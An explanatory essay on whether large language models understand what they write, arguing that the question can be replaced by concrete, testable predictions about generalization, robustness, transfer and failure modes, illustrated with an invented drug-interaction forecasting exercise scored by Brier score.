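# Replacing the question "Does the AI understand?" with testable predictions about generalization

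## What people disagree about when they ask whether a language model understands

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce text of their own. Researchers disagree about whether these programs understand what they write about, and the disagreement matters to doctors, judges, teachers and anyone else who has to decide how far to trust a model's output. Some people who work on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm) and on forecasting AI progress think they can do without verdicts on understanding, which are judgments about whether, or to what degree, a system understands a subject. They want to predict where a model will stay reliable and how it will go wrong. Others answer that nobody can make those predictions for a new system without knowing what goes on inside it,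 and that "understanding" is a fair name for part of that.

### How a language model works

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common splitting method cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer before it and mixes information from earlier text into each vector. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations, and they differ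 from one input to another.

The arithmetic also depends on a second set of numbers, the weights, which stay the same whatever the input. They start out random. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample instructions and answers, and on people's ratings of its outputs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the weights no longer change once the model is in use. Nobody writes rules of grammar or physics into the program, so any such rules it has came from training. This is one reason even developers often find it hard to predict how a model will behave, a difficulty described in *International AI Safety Report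 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

### The dispute in 2023

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) is the standard summary of the argument. Until shortly before it was written, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. For example, a face-recognition program could pick out faces without understanding that faces belong to bodies. The evidence was the systems' brittleness, meaning that they made unpredictable errors and performed poorly on unfamiliar cases. Mitchell and Krakauer call these failures "key indicators" that a system lacks understanding.

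Large language models broke up that agreement. People who credit them with understanding point mostly to performance. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and PaLM, with 540 billion, did well on standard collections of language tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and PaLM often equaled or beat human scores. People on the other side hold that training on text teaches a program the form of language but not its meaning, so a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. They think models seem to understand because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute understanding to a machine at the faintest sign of humanlike language, which is named after a 1960s chatbot.

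In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% said that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% said it could not. The split is hard to interpret because the question concerned what is possible in principle, and each respondent had to decide what "understand" and "nontrivial" meant. Two people could therefore answer differently without disagreeing about any model that existed.

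The best case for treating brittleness as evidence involves BERT, an early language model. On one test, BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted a short argument. One argument held that felons should have the vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to give away the answer. When the group altered the test to remove these clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. Relying on a pattern in the data that happens to go with the right answer is usually called shortcut learning.

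So a failure can show that a good score did not reflect understanding. It is less clear what would show that a model does understand. Mitchell and Krakauer allow that a large enough model might pick up so many statistical patterns that it passes nearly any test without humanlike understanding. If that is right, the absence of brittleness would not establish understanding, even though brittleness counts against it. Their own standard for understanding concerns what is inside the system. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what, and they compare its growth to the path from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's account of gravity. They leave open whether language models form anything like these concepts, and whether enormous stores of correlations might serve the same purpose or amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

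The models have improved a great deal since then, but the dispute continues. Keller and Eisenmann, writing in July 2026, still describe what benchmark (standardized test) scores reveal about a model's cognition as highly disputed. Both camps can find evidence for their views because current systems have what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" abilities, meaning that the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at a basic task.

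### Two accounts of understanding

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "understand" itself. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about it to specify the relation, the system and the target. The system might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to the internet or to a person's prompts, or the model and the person together. The choice of system can change the result. Lin cites a model connected to genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The target matters too, since a system might understand English syntax much better than it understands what English words mean.

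Chen and colleagues find two core accounts of what understanding is. Ability-based accounts define it by what a system can do, such as solving problems or answering questions about what would happen if things were different. They trace one version to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which understanding the word "bottle" means being able to use it appropriately. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system represents or computes inside. This is usually a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and helps produce the system's behavior.

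Both accounts have problems. Anyone who defines understanding by ability can observe only a finite set of performances, and has to say how far beyond them the ability extends. Test scores also become poor evidence once developers optimize a system for the test. If understanding is defined by internal structure instead, a system may have the structure but not use it. If a man keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, few people would say he understands it merely because a study found the law encoded in his brain. The methods for reading a system's internal structure also work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable.

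Either account can be combined with one or both of two optional requirements. The first concerns history. If an image classifier labels a picture "class 949", the label is about strawberries, on this requirement, because the training pictures with that label showed strawberries. The second concerns experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means something the girl has not yet felt. Chen and colleagues observe that people discussing AI mostly bring up experience either to dismiss it as a requirement or to argue that machines don't understand because they lack it. The argument about tickling makes a certain history or experience a condition of understanding, and no test score could meet that condition.

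A useful distinction here is between what constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it. When a law graduate does well on the bar exam, most people take the score as a sign of legal understanding, not as the understanding itself. It is a good sign because people with high scores tend to have other legal knowledge and skills too. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on that exam. Its score is an equally good sign only if the same knowledge and skills go together in GPT-4, and we can't tell that from the exam. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests AI models, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that his field has no consensus on what understanding would mean. His own criterion is whether a model reliably demonstrates a world model. This criterion concerns what is inside the model, although much of the evidence he uses to apply it is behavioral.

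### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations: this far in 1 second, this far in 2 seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared near the Earth's surface. For 2 seconds it returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 meters. On the same test, LOOK-UP returns the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

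LOOK-UP is the cruder program, but it can be the more accurate one at the times in its table. Its entries record real falls, so they include the effect of air friction, which the formula leaves out.

Two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, have the same facts and accept the same test scores, but they disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode picks EQUATION, because it contains the rule that connects time to distance, which is at best implicit in the table. Dr Decode treats the scores as only indirect evidence of what is inside a program, and here anyone can look inside. Running the test again would not help, because they disagree about what its results measure.

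Then someone enters 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 30.6 meters, but LOOK-UP fails because its table has no entry for that time. The first test was a poor measure of ability. An ability-based account that counts performance on new cases now also favors EQUATION, so Dr Benchmark can change sides and still believe that understanding is a matter of ability.

The new input does not settle the matter, because a programmer could patch LOOK-UP to average the two nearest entries. Ignoring air friction, the patched program would average 19.6 meters for 2 seconds and 44.1 for 3 seconds and answer 31.9 meters for 2.5, which is about 4% too far but close enough to pass a lenient test. It would still fail on a time beyond the last entry in the table, but a tester who didn't know there was a table might not think to try one. EQUATION also has limits. It will predict much too great a distance for a feather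 or a parachutist. For reasons like this, Chen and colleagues ask whether its successes show some understanding of falling objects in general or only of something narrower, such as medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

Someone who only uses these programs can get by knowing that LOOK-UP is reliable only for the times in its table and that EQUATION is reliable wherever air friction is small. They don't need to decide whether either program understands anything. This guidance was easy to write because both programs are a few lines long and open to inspection. A language model has billions of weights, so anyone writing similar guidance for one must either rely on tests alone or find a way to look inside it.

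### Terms for making predictions

Generalization is performance on cases that were not in a system's training data. For decades researchers measured it by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. More formal measures now compare scores across datasets that differ in known ways. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) review 449 papers on generalization and explain why researchers came to see the random split as inadequate. Scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Meanwhile, many studies found that models with such excellent scores failed on material that differed from their training data in topic, sentence length or merely the phrasing of the task.

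A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on later. One occurs when a model has learned mostly from Western text and a user asks it about daily life in Ethiopia. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

Robustness means maintaining performance under a distribution shift, or when an input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, adding an irrelevant remark to a math problem can lower a model's accuracy considerably. Safety researchers also use the word more broadly, for safe behavior in a wide range of circumstances. Transfer means using what a system learned on one task to do or learn a different one, as when a program trained to predict the next token can also answer questions.

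A failure mode is a recurring kind of error together with the conditions that produce it. BERT's failure mode on the argument test was to choose the wrong answer once the telltale words no longer pointed to the right one. An error rate of 20% is not a failure mode, because it doesn't indicate when to expect the next error.

Hupkes and colleagues also found that researchers run these tests for different reasons. Some want to know where they can use a model. Others want to know whether the model has really learned the task, and they treat a failure to generalize as proof that it has not. The same experiment can serve both groups, though the first group needs only the result. Lin recommends a question much like the first group's, asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

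People who hold the prediction-only view think safety and forecasting need good predictions of where a model will stay reliable, what it will carry over to new tasks and how it will fail. They think none of this requires deciding whether the model understands, whichever account of understanding one uses.

On the structural view, understanding is a real property of a system's internal organization, and people need to know about that organization to predict and oversee systems that are new or more capable than the ones they have tested. A record of past success cannot replace that knowledge, because only something that persists from case to case can justify trust in an untested case, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*.

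## The argument that predictions are enough

The case for the prediction-only view has three premises:

1. Decisions about safety, and forecasts of AI progress, depend on what a system will do under given conditions.
2. A verdict on understanding bears on those decisions and forecasts only through the predictions it supports.
3. People can share a verdict and make different predictions, or share their predictions and reach different verdicts.

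According to this argument, people who have to make these decisions and forecasts should argue about the predictions directly. Queloz and Beckmann, who think the question of understanding is unavoidable, remark that people dismiss it in practice more often than they defend dismissing it in print. The parts of the argument are therefore scattered, and the oldest dates from 1950.

### Turing's replacement

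Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it within a paragraph. He reasoned that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" fixed the question's meaning, an opinion poll could answer it, which he found absurd. He proposed a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who sit apart from the interrogator, and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

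He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Anyone with a computer, some volunteers and a clock could test this prediction. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

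Turing knew that some readers would reject the substitution, so he thought the original question could not be dropped altogether. He took especially seriously the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose the game because that thinking is so unlike a human's. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. He meant success in the game to count in a machine's favor without failure having to count against it.

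The game shares the main feature of the prediction-only view, which is that it replaces a disputed word with an observable result. But the result would not help much in deciding where to use a machine. If a hospital wants to know whether a model will confuse two drugs with similar names, it learns almost nothing from how often the model fools an interrogator. The hospital needs many narrower predictions.

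Turing came closer to these in a passage about oral exams, where an examiner tries to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorized the poem should be stuck at the first question, because the poem doesn't contain the answer.

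### Dropping the disputed word

People who write about AI safety call the general form of Turing's approach "tabooing" a word, after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. If two people disagree about whether a model understands, they agree to stop using the word "understand" and to say what they expect to see instead.

Public arguments about language models often go the other way. In 2025 the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) asked "Do chatbots really understand?" and presented a debate between Emily Bender, a linguist who helped to coin the term "stochastic parrot" for language models, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a paper that credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence. Suppose a listener goes home convinced that chatbots are just matching patterns. That listener might now expect any of these things:

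- Models do well only on problems that resemble their training text, and larger models will not do better on unfamiliar ones.
- Models memorize answers and never learn a general rule.
- Models contain no representation of the things their text describes.
- Models cannot produce anything original.
- Models cannot make a plan and carry it out.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which the count starts over after a fixed number, as on a clock. At first the network seemed only to have memorized its examples. After a researcher left it training during a vacation, it could also solve problems it had never seen, because it had replaced the memorized answers with a compact general method. This settles the forecast about general rules for this network, but it isn't evidence about whether any model can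 plan.

Every language model matches patterns in a loose sense, since it detects regularities in text and uses them to choose the next token. No experiment could refute the phrase in that sense. The speaker can be wrong only after picking something from the list. The forecast about representations concerns the inside of a model, so giving up the word "understanding" doesn't commit anyone to looking only at outputs.

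### What Krishnan and Carlini actually hold

Queloz and Beckmann say that the philosopher Maya Krishnan and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini dismiss the question of AI understanding. They call this position "indifferentism" and describe it as the belief that nobody should worry much about how a model reaches its outputs as long as they are the ones we want, but neither Krishnan nor Carlini fits that description very well.

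Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarizes Krishnan's 2020 paper as a challenge to the demand that AI systems be interpretable, meaning that people should be able to understand them. This is a different question from whether the systems understand anything. Krishnan complains that it is unclear whether people want to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. An account of the inner workings may not supply a justification. If you ask someone why they gave an answer, you do not want to hear how their neurons fired. Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and would do better to pursue those goals directly and stay open about how to achieve them.

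The prediction-only view applies the same reasoning to a model's own understanding by asking why anyone wanted to know whether the model understands. But Krishnan says that the paper makes no "decisive case" for abandoning interpretability as a concept. Treating something as a means also does not imply that it is a bad means.

In *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, the host asks whether language models reason. Carlini answers that it depends entirely on the definition, and that skeptics choose definitions that exclude language models while enthusiasts choose ones that include them. He would rather check whether a model did what its user wanted. If it gives the right answer every time, he doesn't much care whether it reasoned or "used a lookup table".

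Yet in the same interview, Carlini infers that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model OpenAI released in 2023, must have something inside it that accurately represents a chess board. The model had learned from text that included chess games written as lists of moves, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. It played well and almost always made legal moves, which is hard to do without keeping track of where the pieces are. Carlini even says it has a "relatively good understanding" of the position.

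He also tested the limits of this ability. When he led the model to a position through a series of absurd moves, it usually still played a legal move, but a very strange one. His explanation is that the model had learned to continue games in the style in which they began, and this one looked like a game between two terrible players. When he used the different notation found in old chess books, the model wrote something that resembled a list of moves but had nothing to do with the position. A human player would have been slow in the old notation but would still have continued the game.

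These facts are useful to anyone who wants to rely on the model, and Carlini found them without deciding whether it reasons. He is indifferent to whether the model is a lookup table only if it is right *every* time, which testing can't confirm. This matters in his own field, for example, where ordinary users may never find the one input that breaks a program, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

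### Three versions of the view

People who say that predictions are enough may mean claims of very different strength.

In the behaviorist version of the argument, understanding consists entirely of behavior. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes roughly this position. It defines understanding mathematically in terms of how an agent answers questions within some scope, and argues that question-answering can define understanding as well as test for it. If that is right, a judgment about whether an AI understands is just a summary of predictions about its answers, with nothing further to dispute.

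The paper concedes that any interesting scope contains far too many questions to ask them all, so it uses statistics to work out how many a tester needs to sample. For example, a model that gets 1% of questions wrong has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of answering n randomly chosen questions without an error, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. So a perfect score on 299 random questions is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided later questions come from the same source. The calculation no longer applies if the users change or if one of them is an attacker. The paper also suggests asking for explanations, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions that the tester did not ask.

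On the indifferent version of the argument, understanding may be more than behavior, but it is irrelevant to safety. The best support for this version comes from things people already trust. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that we rely on machines to manufacture auto parts without wondering what they understand. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that people can learn to trust a system by interacting with it, without any explanation of how it works. Heart patients keep checking their pulse after they receive a pacemaker and gradually stop worrying. People who bet on chess trust strong players because of their results, even though they could not follow the players' thinking.

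I would not put much weight on the pacemaker example. The patient does not know how a pacemaker works, but the engineers who designed it do, and its task hardly changes from day to day. Language models get new kinds of requests all the time, and their developers did not design how they answer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* itself allows that language might be a special case where trust does require understanding. It adds that understanding would not be enough for trust, because a system that understands language could use it to deceive.

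The weakest version, the evidential one, holds that understanding matters to safety and forecasting only as a source of predictions. This is the version the three premises support, since premise 2 allows a verdict to matter whenever it helps someone predict.

The evidential version also leaves people free to look inside a model. Queloz and Beckmann report a study of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which found that the model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes eight months after June. The model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts this back to February. Someone who knows this can predict that damaging those neurons should spoil the model's answers about months, weekdays and plain arithmetic together. Test scores alone would not suggest that prediction, so a believer in the evidential version should welcome the finding.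 On this version, people can decide later whether to call the circuit "understanding of addition".

A common complaint about machine learning research does not apply to the evidential version, which allows any kind of evidence and restricts only what the evidence is for. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) objects that most such research assumes, as behaviorist psychology did, that studying behavior is enough to explain what a system can do and what risks it poses. Behaviorism could not account for how people learn language or solve problems, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to studying mental representations. The comparison is a good reason to doubt the behaviorist and indifferent versions.

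This view is then much closer to the structural view, since both sides would examine the model's internals. They still disagree about whether "understanding" refers to something that helps with prediction in general, beyond particular findings like the one about the 28 neurons. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to sort trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones will end up using the concept of understanding under another name.

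### Do safety decisions depend only on what a system will do?

Premise 1 is the least controversial, and Carlini's approach to security illustrates it well. He expects models to remain vulnerable to fairly simple attacks for the foreseeable future. He therefore recommends designing the surrounding system so that a model's mistake, even a completely random one, cannot set off a disastrous action. A designer can follow this advice without any opinion on whether the model understands its instructions. The designer does need an idea of which mistakes are possible and how much harm each would do.

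Developers often do not know the "given conditions" a model will meet, and an attacker will choose conditions to make the model fail. An average over past cases is then the wrong kind of prediction. The premise still holds if "what a system will do" includes what it would do in rare and hostile circumstances, but those predictions are much harder to get.

Some decisions about AI also depend on more than predictions of a system's behavior. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* mentions accountability. People may one day want to hold artificial agents responsible for what they say, and understanding may be a precondition for that, as it often is when we blame a person. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* observes that people tend to accept a model's output on the ground that a reliable process produced it, and its subtitle distinguishes moral from epistemic justification. For example,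 a bank may owe a rejected loan applicant a reason even if its model is nearly always right about who will repay. These cases do not refute Premise 1, which covers only safety and forecasting.

### How far apart can verdicts and predictions come?

Examples of premise 3 are easy to find. Suppose two people agree that Carlini's chess model does not understand chess. One expects it to play illegal moves as soon as a game differs from those it saw in training. The other expects legal moves but poor strategy. The game with the absurd opening supports the second person's prediction, and the old notation supports the first person's. Their shared verdict didn't help them predict either result. Conversely, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, the imaginary scientists who disagreed about two programs for predicting a fall, could agree on every distance that both programs would ever return and still disagree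 about which program understands falling.

This shows only that the connection between verdicts and predictions is loose, not that there is none. Some smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who get it never smoked, but a doctor would still ask about smoking. As with the bar exam, it matters whether the relevant abilities go together in language models as they usually do in people. If they do, "it understands chess" is a quick and fairly good way to make many predictions at once, but otherwise it will mislead. We need experiments to find out whether the abilities go together, because premise 3 can't settle that.

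Arguing about predictions directly also has a practical limit, since it works only for predictions that somebody has thought of. People would test a chess model on the notation of old books only if they suspected that its skill might depend on how the moves are written, and that suspicion is already a rough idea about what the model has learned. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument, because the failures that matter most for safety may be ones nobody has thought of.

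### Block's machine

A famous thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block challenges premise 2. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the claim that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Block starts by repairing Turing's test, which relies too much on the judge. People are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to his imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock replies. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine because of its machinelike style.

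So Block removes the judge. On the best behaviorist account, he suggests, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks, including remarks a questioner never thinks to make.

Block then describes a machine that meets this standard for a conversation of limited length, say an hour. People can type only a finite number of things in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. In his example, programmers have written down all the sensible ones. When the questioner types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on its list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again prints the next line, until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but Block thinks the machine has no intelligence and that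 the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

Block accepts that intelligent beings may work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who behave just like us and whose movies we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours, and he says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the machine because it only looks things up. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behavior, not the nature of its internal processes, shows this.

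If Block is right, the behaviorist version is false, because two systems could give the same replies in every possible conversation even though only one of them is intelligent. It is less clear that his example undermines premise 2. By Block's own description, the machine and an intelligent speaker can match in everything they say and would say. Someone choosing between them for an hour's work at a help desk, and caring only about what they will tell customers, has no reason to prefer either. The example is an extreme case of premise 3, since the predictions about the two systems are identical but the verdicts on their intelligence are opposite.

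A critic could respond that no one ever has the complete set of predictions. A tester sees a few hundred replies and has to guess the rest, and whether those replies came from a table surely matters for that guess. This is a better objection, but the table has to be one that could exist. Suppose the questioner chooses among only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn. After 20 turns there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations to prepare for, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A table with a trillion entries would cover only about four remarks. Any table that someone could build would fail soon after the conversation went beyond its entries, just as LOOK-UP failed when someone entered 2.5 seconds. The difference in internal processing would then produce a difference in behavior that people could test for.

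Turing described a cruder device of this kind, a machine that contains a recording of someone reading a sonnet and a switch to play it. He thought that sustained questioning would rule out such devices. Current language models hold long conversations that nobody has had before, so they cannot be working from a list of whole conversations. They may still depend on many smaller memorized pieces, and showing that Block's table is impossible does not exclude that.

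The reply about size protects premise 2 but does not help the indifferent version. Even if someone could build Block's machine in full, it would stop producing replies after an hour. An hour of testing would not reveal this, however well the testers chose their questions, but someone who knew how the machine worked could predict exactly when the replies would stop.

### Moral status

Premise 2 is about safety and forecasting, so it leaves out at least one important question about AI systems, which is whether they can suffer. If they can, people have a reason to treat them differently, even if this makes no difference to any prediction about their outputs. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that consciousness is somewhat mysterious, but that he did not need to solve the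 mystery to answer his own question. Someone who only wants to know when a model will fail does not need to solve it either.

Predictions about generalization are not enough for someone who wants to know whether switching a model off could wrong it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that not knowing how models work inside makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient and might deserve rights. Knowing whether a model understands would not settle that either, because a system might understand tax law thoroughly and feel nothing, and a newborn lamb can certainly be in pain though it understands very little.

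## How to turn a claim about understanding into a testable prediction

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to warn its doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and it asks two forecasters for advice. Ines says the model understands drug interactions, and Tom says it doesn't. (Ines, Tom, the model and all its results are invented.)

Ines and Tom have both seen the model's excellent scores on standard questions, so more of those questions won't settle their disagreement. When the hospital asks what they expect to happen, their disagreement becomes more specific. Ines thinks the model has learned a rule, roughly that if one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another, the other will build up. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin, so in a patient who takes both drugs, simvastatin builds up and can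 cause serious muscle damage. Tom thinks the model has memorized which drug pairs its training text describes as dangerous.

The rule and memorization hypotheses predict the same answers on well-known pairs. An experiment with a much simpler task shows how little we can learn from such agreement. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a language model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. In these strings, the two letters occur equally often and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings such as abaa, which already break the rule about order, and checked whether it would still make the numbers of a's and b's equal, here by adding bb. It did so 43.7% of the time. They also trained two other models with extra data meant to encourage or discourage this. All three models did equally well on ordinary test strings but behaved very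 differently on the ones that broke the order rule.

The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the kinds of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit its data. The ordinary test scores would not have revealed this bias. Ines and Tom likewise need cases where their hypotheses predict different results.

### What the forecasters have to settle first

"It will cope with unfamiliar drugs" is still too vague, because Ines and Tom could look at the same results and both say they were right. They need to settle six things in advance:

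- the system, which means the exact weights, any tools, and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers
- the reference cases, here 500 well-known pairs of drugs
- the change from those cases, for example from real drugs to made-up ones
- the measure, such as the share of wrong answers
- the threshold that separates a correct prediction from an incorrect one
- the date of scoring, since developers update and withdraw models

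The choice of measure matters because an average can hide the most serious errors. A model that is right 98% of the time might still wrongly tell a doctor that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe to take together. *Understanding Understanding* therefore sets both a minimum average score, such as 0.7 out of 1, and a limit on how often the system may give a ridiculous answer, defined as one that scores zero. "I don't know" can score anywhere from zero to full marks, depending on the question.

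The cap is expensive to check. To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a model must give ridiculous answers to no more than about 0.05% of questions. A test of a thousand questions with no ridiculous answers isn't enough to establish that, but a test of ten thousand is. If an expert grades each answer for $10, the larger test costs $100,000, and the hospital has to pay again when the developer retrains the model.

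Ines and Tom also have to decide how much to reveal about the change. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a good pattern. A person or an AI model first explores a small grid world without any goal, then has to do a task in an altered version of it. The testers announce the kind of task beforehand, such as noticing when the world starts to behave differently, but keep the details secret. They score only behavior. In a trial with 43 of these worlds, 517 people did much better than five leading models of the time. Ines and Tom can likewise announce that some questions will involve made-up drugs and keep the questions themselves private until the day of the test.

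### Four quantities to predict

Ines and Tom make four predictions, each about a different quantity.

**Made-up drugs.** Call the distribution of reference cases P and the distribution of new cases Q. Each new question describes a drug that does not exist, names the enzyme that breaks it down, and asks what will happen if the patient also takes a certain real drug. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as a loss of 0. The quantity is the gap in expected loss:

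gap = E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss]

E_Q and E_P are the averages over the two distributions. If the model gets 3% of the familiar questions wrong and 9% of the new ones, the gap is 6 percentage points. The prediction is that the gap will be at most 10 points.

**Brand names.** Some changes should make no difference to the answer. Simvastatin is also sold as Zocor and clarithromycin as Biaxin, so a question about one pair of names should get the same answer as a question about the other. If x is a question, x′ is the same question with brand names, and f is the model's answer, then

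survival rate = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)]

The prediction is that at least 95% of answers will survive. This number means little without an accuracy score, because a model that replied "no interaction" to everything would have a survival rate of 100%.

**The color code.** To measure transfer, the forecasters use a private code that the hospital puts on prescriptions. Red means that one drug makes the other build up, blue means that it makes the other disappear too fast, and white means neither. Nobody tells the model what the colors stand for. It sees labeled examples of well-known pairs and then has to color other well-known pairs. Let n be the number of examples after which a model gets 90% right:

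relative cost = n(model) / n(baseline)

The baseline is a smaller model from the same company. Without a baseline, we couldn't tell whether a model learned from 40 examples because it was clever or because the task was easy. The prediction is that the larger model will need at most half as many examples as the smaller one.

**Rare pairs.** The natural way to write down a failure mode is as a conditional probability:

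Pr(type of error | features of the input)

Here the error is a missed interaction. The cases have two features: the drugs interact through a shared enzyme, and hardly any published article mentions them together. The prediction is that the model will miss at least 30% of these interactions. This weakness could easily go unnoticed in an overall error rate, because doctors seldom prescribe most of these pairs.

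### Scoring the forecasts

Ines and Tom agree on how probable each result would be if the model had the rule, and if it had only memorized pairs. These numbers are guesses here, though Ines and Tom could base them on experience with similar models or on a profile of the model's separate abilities. They disagree about how probable it is that the model has the rule, which Ines puts at 80% and Tom at 20%. Neither considers a third hypothesis.

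Each forecast is then a weighted average. For made-up drugs, Ines gets 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, and Tom gets 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. The table gives all the invented probabilities and results.

| Prediction | If rule | If memorized | Ines | Tom | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up drugs: gap of at most 10 points | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.30 | True (6 points) | 6 |
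| Brand names: at least 95% survive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | True (97%) | 1 |
| Color code: at most half the examples | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | False (two thirds) | 0.5 |
| Rare pairs: at least 30% missed | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | False (12%) | 2.7 |

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, measures how close forecasts were to the results. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast probability and its result (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

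Ines: (0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.163

Tom: (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.3025 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.291

Ines did better overall, though Tom did better on the color code. Tom would have done better by saying 50% every time. Four predictions are far too few to show that Ines is the better forecaster.

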